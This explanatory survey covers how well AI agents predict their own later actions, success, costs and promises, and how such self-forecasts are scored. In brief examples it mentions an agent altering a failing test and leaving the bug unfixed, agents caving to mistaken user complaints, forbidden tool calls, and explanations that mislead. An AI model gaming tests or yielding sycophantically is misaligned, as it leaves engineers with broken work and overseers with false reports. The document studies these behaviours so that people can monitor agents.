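# How well language model agents predict their own later actions in long tasks

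## What does it mean for an AI agent to predict its own later actions?

A language model agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps through tools, such as a command line or a web browser. Some of these agents now work alone for hours, and the people who give them work often ask them first what they will do, whether they will succeed, how long it will take, and whether they will keep to the plan. The agent's answer is a self-forecast, a statement a model makes beforehand about what it will do or how its work will turn out.

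People want an agent to predict its own actions for practical reasons. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, begin with a software engineer who wants to know the odds of success before she asks a coding agent to repair a broken login service. If she approves the agent's plan, her approval is meaningful only if the agent then roughly follows it. Anyone monitoring the work can also compare the agent's behaviour with its forecast. Developers have an interest in predictions too, because testing is limited. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, point out that behavioural tests cover only a small fraction of the situations a deployed model may meet, and that long interactions with tools are expensive to stage. Asking the model would cost far less, but would help only if its answers were accurate.

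### A bug fix that takes several hours

Suppose an agent has to fix a login service that lets people in when the password field is empty. The bug comes from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, where two automatic tests help decide whether the fix worked. One checks that the service rejects an empty password, and the other checks that it rejects a missing one. Suppose also that the code is old and tangled, so the fix takes the agent most of an afternoon.

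The model in this agent only reads text and produces more text. The harness does everything else. It is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and the record of its earlier steps. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the harness is a loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls to whatever carries them out. For the login bug, the harness sends the model the engineer's request and a list of tools. The model writes a call to search the code for the word "password". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats for perhaps several hundred rounds. The United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* also counts the configuration as part of the harness. This is sensible because a changed instruction or a missing tool can alter what the agent does while the model stays the same.

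A run is one complete attempt at the task, from the first instruction to the last action. Anthropic distinguishes the record of an attempt from its outcome, which is the state of the world after the attempt. For example, the agent may finish by saying that the login page is secure, but the outcome is whether the service still accepts an empty password.

At each round the model can read only the text in its context window, which includes its own earlier output. The window has a fixed size, and a few hours of work can exceed it. The harness may then remove old tool results or have the model write a summary that replaces the older text, which is called compaction. By the third hour, the agent may be working from its own summary of the first hour. A complete log can be kept elsewhere, but as Anthropic notes, it is difficult to know in advance which parts later steps will need.

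When Anthropic evaluates "an agent", it evaluates the harness and the model working together. A model that predicts its own run is therefore predicting the behavior of a system it is only one part of. Unless someone has described the rest of that system to it, the model may lack information about when its memory will shrink or which tools it will have.

### What a self-forecast can be about

The same repair gives rise to quite different questions, and different evidence settles each of them.

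| Target | A question about the login repair | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| A property of one answer | Will the first reply ask for details or start searching the code? | The reply |
| A behaviour rate | In a hundred such runs, how often would the agent alter a failing test and leave the bug alone? | Many repeats of the same situation |
| Success | Will the service reject empty and missing passwords at the end? | The final state of the code |
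| Time and token cost | How many hours will it take, and how many tokens? | The clock and the usage record |
| The sequence of steps | Which files will the agent read and change, and in what order? | The record of the run |
| A kept promise | Will the agent message the engineer when the overnight tests finish? | What the agent did, and whether she had let it off |

A behaviour rate is how often a model does a given thing when the same situation is repeated. A single run cannot confirm or refute a rate of 5%, so checking it requires many runs. Blandfort and Pawar use behaviour rates as prediction targets. In one of their settings, the model answers exam questions on a subject, and the rate is how often it abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back.

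Kaddour and colleagues write an agent's chance of success as a conditional probability, P(agent succeeds on *t* | *I*), where *t* is the task and *I* is the information available when the question is asked. Before the work starts, *I* contains the bug report and the code. Halfway through, it also contains the steps so far, and at the end it contains the proposed repair. These are three forecasts of the same event, and they need not be equally accurate. They are self-predictions only in a loose sense, because one agent does the work and another estimates its chances. The two agents share a model but may have different instructions and information.

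Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write, and providers usually charge by the token. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), the agent estimates how many tokens it will use on a coding task before starting it. The protocol in *TokenCast* (2026) repeats the question at later points in the run and asks only for the remaining cost. Its instructions include a warning that old messages and tool results can stay in the context window, and that every later call that reads them again adds to the bill. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and every call resends the whole history, a run of 100 steps reads about 5 million tokens and a run of 200 steps about 20 million. An agent that expects half as many steps as it takes will therefore underestimate the tokens it reads by about a factor of four.

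A forecast of an agent's steps can cover a whole run or only the next step. *Speculate While You Reason* (2026) studies predictions of the agent's next tool call, which the harness can then issue ahead of time. This is a different kind of problem from predicting the two-hundredth call at the start of a run.

### Why later actions are hard to foresee

The usual formal description of an agent shows where the difficulty lies. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, defines an agent's policy, π, as a rule that takes the whole history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. Write *h*₀ for the history at the start, *h*ₜ for the history at step *t* and *a*ₜ for the action the agent then takes. The chance of a particular action at step *t*, seen from the start, is

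P(*a*ₜ | *h*₀) = Σ P(*h*ₜ | *h*₀) × π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ)

where the sum runs over every history that might have built up by then. The model supplies π. The weights P(*h*ₜ | *h*₀) depend on much else, including what is wrong with the login service.

An agent's action late in a long task depends on the model, chance in sampling, what the environment has shown the agent, and the text the agent has written by then. When the agent predicts that action at the start of the task, it has only the model. Even the model is of limited help, because a network can make certain choices without being able to describe them.

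An agent's actions depend partly on chance because the harness normally samples the model's words from a probability distribution. Anthropic warns that an agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If an agent would fix the login bug in 75% of attempts, and nothing more is known about the next attempt, the best forecast is a 75% chance of success. The chance of three successes in a row is about 42%. Even a forecaster that knew the model perfectly would be wrong about a quarter of the time if it had to answer yes or no.

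The environment contains facts that the agent has not yet looked up. For example, a bug may be in a third-party library that the bug report never mentions. Tools also don't report everything that happens. Deleting a file can change the state of the system without producing any informative output (*From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, 2026). Blandfort and Pawar allow for this when they interpret their own tests. On tasks with tools, their forecaster sees only the opening state, so a poor forecast may reflect the difficulty of foreseeing a long interaction as well as poor self-knowledge.

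Conditional forecasts can separate these difficulties, at least in theory. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) describes an agent by how probable each sequence of actions would be in response to a fixed sequence of future observations. For example, "If the tests still fail after my first change, I will look at how the service stores sessions" is a conditional forecast, and it is mostly about the model. Without the condition, it would also be a forecast about the login service.

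The agent's own writing is the least obvious of the four. If the agent notes ten minutes in that the fault is probably in the session store, that note becomes part of the history, and every later step conditions on it, right or wrong. A summary made to save space might keep the guess and lose the evidence for it. For a related reason, an engineer at Anthropic who was building a harness for coding runs of several hours had a planning agent stick to the product and the high-level design. A mistaken technical detail in the plan would carry over into everything built on it. Drift, a gradual departure from the original goal or instructions, has other causes as well. The forecast can also become part of the history. If the harness leaves it in the window, the agent will read it as it works and may act to match it. A forecast made in a separate conversation has no such influence.

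These uncertainties affect some prediction targets more than others. A forecaster that guesses each step correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, has less than an 8% chance of getting fifty steps in a row right. But many different sequences of steps can produce a working login page, so an agent could predict its exact steps badly and still estimate its chance of success well. It could also predict well how often it will behave in a given way, though whether models make good forecasts of either kind has to be tested.

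### Forecasts, plans and commitments

An agent that writes "I will run the full test suite before I finish" could be making a forecast, stating part of a plan or making a promise, and the wording alone does not show which.

*A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004) explains the difference between predicting an action and intending it with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example, "I am going to fail this exam." If a student has failed every earlier exam in the course, this is a prediction, and the past results are evidence for it. A student who wants to annoy their parents could say the same words to express an intention, which is supported by a reason for acting. In the test suite example, "I ran it in nine of my last ten repairs" supports a forecast, while "Changes to login code often break other pages" supports a plan.

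Forecasts and plans also fail differently. A forecast is judged only by its accuracy, so a forecast that the agent would run the suite was mistaken if the agent does not run it. A plan guides action, and the agent may be right to revise it. When someone does not do what they intended, and the cause is not a false belief about the means or about what is possible, then in Anscombe's words "the mistake is not one of judgment but of performance". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) also describes Michael Bratman's account, in which plans are typically partial and people fill them in as circumstances change. Suchman made a similar point in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985) against AI researchers who treated plans as models of action. She compared a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will also see the terrain itself.

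An agent can plan to do something without predicting that it will do it. Many philosophers think that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, and it is odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not." Bratman's counterexample is a forgetful person who intends to mail the bills on the way to work but does not believe that it will happen. Similarly, an agent could include the full test suite in its plan and give a 60% chance of getting that far, without contradicting itself. The distinction between plans and forecasts applies whether or not a language model really has intentions, because it concerns what a statement is for and how people should judge it.

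A commitment is a statement that an agent will do something, made in a way that invites someone else to rely on it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from research on multi-agent systems. Under this definition, a debtor owes a creditor a certain action once some condition holds and within some window of time, unless something releases the debtor. In "I'll message you when the overnight tests finish", the agent is the debtor, the engineer is the creditor, and the end of the tests is the condition. An older use of the word in agent theory meant only persistence in one's own intentions, which involves no creditor. Much of what an agent says about its next steps also falls outside the definition, including descriptions of a plan ("Let me check that", followed at once by a search) or of an ability ("I can set reminders").

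An agent may revise a plan more freely than a promise because a promise has a creditor, the person to whom the agent owes the action. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) holds that only the creditor, or someone authorised by the creditor or the operator's policy, can release the agent from a promise. By default, a colleague who writes "don't bother" in the shared channel can't do so, and neither can the engineer's manager. A promise also gives the engineer the right to require the action, which is different from information about whether the agent will do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) reports David Owens's view that people often want authority over what another person does, in addition to any interest in knowing what that person will do. For example, someone who has been promised a lift home has the right to require it,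 even if the driver is unreliable.

Suppose the agent discovers that the full test suite takes nine hours, so it runs only the login tests. If it had forecast a full run, the forecast was wrong. If it had planned a full run, it may have improved the plan by changing it. It broke a promise only if it had told the engineer she could count on the full run and she had not released it from that commitment.

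### Where a forecast could come from

When a model is asked how often it skips the full test suite, it might draw in some way on the same dispositions that will later produce the behaviour. It might use general knowledge of AI systems, since people have written a good deal about what coding agents tend to do. Or it might read the record of its earlier runs, if someone supplies one. Any of these methods could produce the same answer, such as "about one time in five", so the answer alone is not enough to tell which one the model used.

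How useful a model's prediction is depends partly on its source. General knowledge about AI agents doesn't distinguish the model from its competitors, and anyone can read a record of its past behavior. A model could show privileged access only by consulting itself, which would mean using information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence would lack. Blandfort and Pawar try to separate these sources by asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" and by giving another model the same history to read. An engineer deciding whether to hand over one repair may not care where an accurate estimate came from. The source matters more to her when the model is new, because it has no record yet and general knowledge is mostly about its predecessors.

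## How is a prediction about oneself scored?

Suppose an agent gives itself an 80% chance of success on each of ten repairs, and three of them work. The agent was too confident, but how poor its forecasts were depends on the measure. A change can greatly improve the agent's score on one measure without improving it on another.

### Brier score, calibration error and AUROC

Let *p*ᵢ be the forecast for task *i*, and let the outcome *y*ᵢ be 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the two over *N* tasks:

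Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. In the example, each success adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each failure adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the score is (3 × 0.04 + 7 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.46. Predicting 30% every time would have scored 0.21, and even predicting 50% would have scored 0.25. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the Brier score is strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets its best expected score only by stating the true probability.

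Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. To measure it, researchers often sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of tasks that succeeded. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*N*) × |*s*ₘ − *f*ₘ|

Bin *m* holds *n*ₘ forecasts that average *f*ₘ, and *s*ₘ is the share that succeeded. All ten forecasts in the example fall in one bin, so the error is |0.3 − 0.8| = 0.5.

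Calibration error can depend heavily on the choice of bins. Suppose an agent says 90% on five tasks and fails them all, then says 10% on five others and completes them all. With ten bins, its calibration error is 0.9. With a single bin, the average forecast and the success rate are both 50%, so the error is zero. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a forecaster can also push the error towards zero by always stating the overall success rate.

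Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the tasks that succeed than to those that fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(*p*⁺ > *p*⁻) + ½ P(*p*⁺ = *p*⁻)

where *p*⁺ is the forecast for the success and *p*⁻ the forecast for the failure. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Only the order of the forecasts affects it, so an agent can be absurdly overconfident and still score 1.

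| Forecasts on ten tasks, three of which succeed | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30% on every task | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 99% on the three successes, 98% on the rest | 0.67 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 60% on five tasks that include the three successes, 0% on the rest | 0.12 | 0 | 0.86 |

Shifting every forecast from 80% to 30% removes the calibration error and more than halves the Brier score. But AUROC stays at chance, and the engineer still has no idea which three repairs will work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the general result behind this, that any strictly proper score splits into a calibration part and a discrimination part. When the forecast is the same number *p* on every task and the success rate is *s*, the split is simple:

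Brier = (*p* − *s*)² + *s*(1 − *s*)

For the overconfident agent this is 0.25 + 0.21. The shift removes the 0.25, but the agent can reduce the 0.21 only by telling the tasks apart, as it does in the last row of the table.

Anyone with a record of past runs can correct calibration without the agent's help. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, which passes every forecast through one fitted curve, and reduced the calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews of finished work to 0.01. A rising curve keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it cannot improve AUROC. The same paper examined whether telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs helped it tell good repairs from bad ones or only shifted its forecasts. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt lowered confidence by 0.11 on repairs that worked and by 0.12 on repairs that failed, which is close to a uniform shift.

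### Skill over a dummy predictor

A high score may reflect an easy question. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models whether a given change to a prompt would change their answer. If a model's answer changes in only 5% of cases, it can score 0.95 by always predicting "no". They therefore compare each model with a dummy predictor, which knows how often each outcome occurs overall but nothing about the case at hand. It always gives the most common answer, or the average when the answer is a number. Skill is the difference:

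Skill = model's score − dummy predictor's score

where both scores run from 0 to 1 and higher is better. To apply this to the ten repairs, take one minus the Brier score. The agent gets 0.54 and the dummy, which says 30% every time, gets 0.79, so the agent's skill is −0.25.

This comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because the dummy uses the collection's 30% success rate, taken from the results, and the agent was not told that rate when it made predictions about the ten repairs. An agent can therefore have negative skill because it doesn't know how hard the collection is, even if it ranks the tasks well. AUROC is worth reporting alongside skill because it measures only the ranking.

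### When the same task can end differently

A prediction is harder to score when the agent's result varies from one run to the next. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in real business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), collected 60,000 runs from three models on a set of 500 software repairs. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, succeeded on a single attempt 34.4% of the time on average, but would succeed five times in a row on only 15.5% of the tasks. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, did not make the runs identical. Pairs of runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

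If each of the ten repairs had a 30% chance of success, a forecaster that knew this would still expect a Brier score of 0.21. If three were certain to work and seven were certain to fail, a perfect forecaster would score zero. There is no way to tell these cases apart by running each task only once.

The remedy is to repeat each task and use the share of successes to estimate the probability of success, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) does. The same method can estimate how often a model behaves in a particular way. In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, Claude Opus 4.7 predicted a 92% chance that its code for a small programming problem would call a built-in function from a given list, but only one of five sampled solutions did. Five samples give a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 18 percentage points. They are still enough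 to show that 92% was too high, because a true rate of 92% would produce one or no such solutions in a set of five only about once in 5,000 sets.

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) works out how much the remaining noise adds to the squared error. If the true rate is μ, the rate measured from *k* samples is *m*, and the forecast is *p*, then on average

(*p* − *m*)² = (*p* − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)/*k*

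With a true rate of 30%, the last term is 0.21 for a single run and 0.021 for ten runs. Researchers can estimate this term as *m*(1 − *m*)/(*k* − 1) and subtract it from the score. The correction is the same for every forecaster tested on the same measurements, so it changes their scores but not their ranking.

Blandfort and Pawar score forecasts of rates mainly by the correlation between predicted and measured rates across situations. They also report the average absolute error and the signed bias, which is negative when a model understates its rates. Because the measurements are noisy, they estimate a noise ceiling, which is the correlation a perfect predictor would reach. They simulate two sets of measurements from the observed rates and sample sizes, correlate the two sets, and average the correlation over 300 pairs. The ceiling is the square root of this average, because both simulated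 sets are noisy but a perfect predictor's forecasts are not. If the average correlation is 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, and a forecaster with a correlation of 0.4 has reached half the ceiling.

Blandfort and Pawar discard cases with a ceiling below about 0.71, where measurement error outweighs signal. They also have to discard cases in which a model never misbehaves, because there are no differences between situations to predict. The method is therefore of little use for the best-behaved models, even though their rare failures may be what an overseer most wants to foresee.

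### Asking without disturbing the run

Stopping an agent to ask for a forecast can change what it does next, because the exchange stays in its context window. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested eleven models on four behavioural tasks. In a test of deference, the models gave way 55% of the time when the conversation began with the task, but 17% of the time when a general personality questionnaire that never mentioned deference came first. Behaviour also shifted on two other tasks, but barely changed on the fourth, a test of implicit bias.

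Asking a model for its forecast during the run can also make the forecast look more accurate than it is. When Kocielnik and colleagues asked specifically about deference, stated intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.47 when both were in the same conversation and at −0.07 when they were in separate ones. Much of the apparent accuracy came from the models acting on text that was still in their context. The researchers recommend separate sessions for tests meant to predict behaviour in use.

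An agent might benefit from reading its own forecasts. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) had Gemini models write down their main claims, the evidence and their confidence before reading a user's complaint. In one set of code reviews, mistaken complaints led Gemini 4.0 Argon to break correct work 8.9% of the time without this record and never with it. The agents also received a rule for using the record, so the confidence figures alone may not explain the change.

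However, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking for confidence left accuracy unchanged on eight short question tasks. I would not expect much effect on such tasks, since a short answer leaves few later steps for the request to influence.

 A run of several hundred steps leaves many more.

A forecast made before the work starts can be scored by having the agent do the task in a separate conversation. *AgentTime* (2026) asks an agent how long a task will take, then times the agent on the same task in a new run. A forecast made in the middle of a run needs a different method, because the agent must know what has happened so far.

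In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) score predictions by replaying finished runs. They record the agent's full run, then give the same model the record up to a chosen turn, with a summary of the spending so far, and ask how much more it will need. They repeat this for every turn except the last and compare each answer with what the agent spent after that turn in the original run. Because the run is already over, the questions cannot affect it. They chose not to ask during the live run because the questions would have added to its spending.

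Replay compares the forecast with one continuation, although the agent might have continued differently from the same point. For some of their training data, Zeng and colleagues generate a new continuation by altering a recorded conversation at a chosen point and having the model continue to the end. Running the agent several times from an unaltered point would show how often it succeeds, or behaves in a given way, from that point. For a coding agent, this requires restoring the files as well as the text. If the harness had compacted the early history, the replay must also show the forecaster the summary the agent had at the time, since the full log would contain more information.

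### Is the forecast about this model?

Accurate self-forecasts are not always evidence of self-knowledge. Suppose models A and B sometimes skip the full test suite, and do so more often when it is slow. The figures in this table are invented.

| Time the suite takes | A skips it | B skips it | A's forecast for itself | A's forecast for AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
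| 10 minutes | 20% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| 1 hour | 40% | 50% | 45% | 45% |
| 9 hours | 80% | 90% | 85% | 85% |

Model A's forecasts for itself are off by only 5 percentage points in every row and correlate with its behaviour at 0.99. A dummy predictor that always predicts 35% is off by 25 points on average. But A gives the same forecasts for AI agents in general, and those are off by 5 points for model B too. A has predicted that agents skip slow tests, but its forecasts give no evidence that it can predict how it differs from B, such as that it skips ten-minute suites twice as often as B does.

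The generic-subject control tests whether a model's answers draw on self-knowledge by asking the same question about AI agents in general instead of "you". Blandfort and Pawar also score each model's answers against the measured behaviour of every other model. Answers that draw on self-knowledge should fit the model that gave them better than they fit the others.

Another control is to have a different model forecast the same target from the same information. If the other model does as well, the information was probably enough without any privileged access. If it does better, the result is harder to interpret, because a model with some private information about itself could still lose to a stronger forecaster. Zeng and colleagues found that a Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model did.

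The measured behaviour of other models provides a forecast that involves no questions at all. Blandfort and Pawar average the other models' rates in each situation and use the average as the prediction. This also shows how much there is to know about a particular model. If the average correlates with the model's behaviour at *r* and the noise ceiling is *c*, they estimate the share of measurable variation that is specific to the model as

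1 − (*r*/*c*)²

With *r* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.8, the share is about 44%. When the share is near zero, the model behaves like its peers, so a failure to show self-knowledge means little. The estimate depends on which other models are in the pool. Some of the remaining variation may also be impossible for any model to report.

### Scoring a range of costs

An agent that expects to need "30,000 to 50,000 more tokens" has given a range, which calls for another score. Lin and colleagues multiply coverage by tightness. If the agent actually needs *R* more tokens and its range runs from *L* to *H*, then

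Score = coverage × max(0, 1 − (*H* − *L*)/*R*)

Coverage is 1 if *R* lies within the range and 0 otherwise. If the agent needs 40,000 tokens, the range above covers the true figure and is 20,000 wide, so it scores 1 × (1 − 20,000/40,000) = 0.5. A range of 35,000 to 45,000 would score 0.75. A range of 10,000 to 60,000 would score zero despite containing the true figure, because its width exceeds that figure. A range of 20,000 to 39,000 would also score zero, because it misses by 1,000. Every range that misses scores zero, however close it is, so Lin and colleagues also report how far the middle of the range is from the true figure.

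The interval score covers only runs that succeed, and an agent that declares such a run impossible gets zero. A separate measure covers whether the agent recognised failure in failed runs, so a good interval score does not show that an agent knows when to give up.

Forecasts of token use need a simple baseline too. Lin and colleagues extrapolate from the average number of tokens used per turn. If an agent has used 10,000 tokens in 3 of 12 turns, this baseline predicts that it will use 30,000 more. The method works in their warehouse simulation, where the number of turns is fixed, but nobody knows in advance how many turns the login repair will take.

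For single estimates of time, *AgentTime* separates a general bias from a failure to notice which tasks are long. It fits the line

log(forecast) = α + β log(actual time) + error

If β is 1, forecasts grow in proportion to the actual times, and α shows whether they are too high or too low by a constant factor. If β is 0.5, a task that takes four times as long gets a forecast only twice as long. Multiplying every forecast by a constant can correct α but leaves β unchanged.

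### What to record over a long run

When a run lasts several hours, researchers should collect forecasts at several points, such as the start, the first diagnosis and each later quarter of the run. Lin and colleagues found that later forecasts can be better or worse than the first, depending on the model and the task. Researchers should score each point separately, because pooling every turn makes a run of 200 turns count twenty times as much as a run of 10, even though all the forecasts in a run concern the same outcome.

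The test should also separate errors about the environment from errors about the agent. Blandfort and Pawar distinguish outcomes that depend only on the model's response, such as whether it makes a forbidden tool call, from those that depend on facts outside the model, such as whether an exam answer is correct. A model could predict its answer exactly and still be wrong about whether that answer is correct.

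In the login repair, researchers could pause the replay after the agent has written its first change but before the tests run. They would ask the model how likely the tests are to pass and, if they fail, how likely the agent is to inspect the session store next. Suppose the model answers 90% and 80%. The tests fail, and when the researchers continue the run ten times from that failure, the agent inspects the session store next in six of them. The squared error is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for the test forecast and (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 for the action forecast, so the model predicted its own next action much more accurately than the test result.

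## Can models predict their own answers to a single prompt?

The simplest thing a model can predict about itself is its answer to one short prompt. It doesn't have to anticipate how an environment will respond or keep track of a long history. Researchers can also check the prediction easily by giving the model the same prompt in a separate conversation.

The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) included an early test of this kind among many questions about what models know about themselves. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that several models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, predicted their own outputs fairly well. On another task, models had to predict which of two decision rules they would use when both fitted a scenario equally well, and every model scored only slightly above chance.

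### Training models on facts about themselves

In *Looking Inward* (October 2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues tested whether a model has information about its own behaviour that another model could not learn from examples of that behaviour. They asked models hypothetical questions, such as what the second character of their output would be if they were given the words "Near the summits of Mount". If the model writes "Fuji" in a separate conversation, the correct prediction is "u". They asked for a property of the output because a model asked for the output itself could simply answer the prompt. Other properties included whether a number would be even and whether a choice would favour wealth. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

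At first, the models predicted their own answers only about as well as a dummy predictor. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy on datasets outside the training set rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

That gain alone is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because such examples would teach any model what GPT-4o tends to write. So the researchers also trained a second model on the same number of examples of GPT-4o's behaviour and compared the two.

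| Model to predict | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the result. In a separate test, more data did not close the gap, and GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

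Two further results are harder to explain by memorised examples. The training data contained only each model's most likely answer, not its probability. Even so, training reduced the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities for the second letter of animal names from 23.0 to 8.7 points. Training another model on Llama's answers reduced the gap only to 21.3. Binder and colleagues also fine-tuned the GPT-4o that could predict itself on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how it answered other prompts. On prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%, although its training included no hypothetical questions about its new behaviour.

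Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. In a single pass through the network, a model might first work out its likely answer and then the requested property of that answer. This would explain why the method failed on longer outputs, where the trained models could not beat the dummy predictor at predicting the length of a response, the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story.

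The advantage also disappeared on a more practical task, predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change the model's answer. Llama's predictions about itself were correct 74.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o's predictions about Llama. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, the training consistently helped only with a token-prediction task that resembled the training questions.

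### Self-knowledge or resemblance?

Models tend to be best at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. A model could therefore predict itself best without any special access to its own workings. To tell whether similarity or special access explains its accuracy, researchers need pairs of nearly identical models.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured which sentence each model gave the higher probability. They also asked the model which was the better sentence. They then correlated the answers of each model A with the probabilities of each model B. In simplified form, their analysis fits

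*r*(A's answers, B's probabilities) = *a* + *b* × similarity(A, B) + *c* × same(A, B)

where "same" is 1 if A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, *c* should be positive. Song and colleagues found that *b* was positive but found no sign of a positive *c*. At equal similarity, a model's answers in fact fitted its own probabilities slightly worse than those of other models in its family. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same pattern. The correlations in the grammar experiment were also weak, never above 0.25 even within one model.

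These results don't directly contradict those of Binder and colleagues, whose models also did poorly before training. The dispute is about what the trained models learned. Song and colleagues point out that the earlier study did not control for similarity between models. One test would be to train a near twin of Llama on Llama's answers and see whether it predicted them less accurately than Llama did. The experiment with the altered GPT-4o is close to this test, since the model was nearly the same before and after the change. But the altered model was still more similar to itself than to its predecessor, so similarity could explain that result too.

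Lindsey accepts part of each side's case. He thinks models predict their own answers better than other models can, because each has access to its own learned abstractions, the internal features it uses to process text. But he doesn't think this shows that a model is aware of its own processing. He prefers to call the ability self-modelling and to keep "introspection" for access to present internal states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make a similar distinction. They say introspection requires both privileged access and internal representations that are about the model's other representations. Self-simulation would meet only the first requirement.

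The second requirement is unnecessary for forecasting, because a prediction can be accurate whether or not the model was aware of anything. Privileged access matters more, because without it an engineer could ask a more capable model for the prediction.

The strongest recent evidence for such access comes from explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, make and explain decisions such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted the decision on a slightly different case, with and without the explanation. The measure was the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

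gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% removes a third of the errors, so its gain is one third. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models, even stronger ones, that had made the same decision. Matching models on one decision is a looser control than the near twins used by Song and colleagues, so resemblance may still account for some of the difference.

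Explanations can also mislead. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the four women on the other path, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, judges the evidence on privileged access to be mixed. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes looking inside the network instead, to check whether a model's decision and its report about that decision share the same computation. This would not require comparing one model's score with another's.

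### The Self-Execution Benchmark

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) gave three tests to 15 models with no special training. In the first, a model listed five words it associated with a target word, and in a separate session predicted which of several words it had listed. The best model, o4-mini, was right 63% of the time. In the second, the models predicted whether they would answer or refuse about 1,000 requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32% of the time. Most models erred by predicting that they would refuse requests they then answered.

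In the third test, models ranked four exam questions by how hard they would find them, taking into account both whether they would answer correctly and how many tokens they would need. Large models ordered about 70% of pairs correctly and small ones about 60%. Four reasoning models were better at answering the questions than four comparable models without reasoning, but ranked them about equally well, averaging 68.3% of pairs correct compared with 68.7%.

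Ezra and colleagues compare all these scores with 50%, the result of random guessing. This standard is too easy for the word test, because most of the words offered were not on the models' lists, so always answering "no" would have scored above 50%. In the refusal test, each model also judged whether its own response counted as an answer, so a wrong score could come from a poor prediction or from a poor judgement afterwards.

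### Nine kinds of question about one's own behaviour

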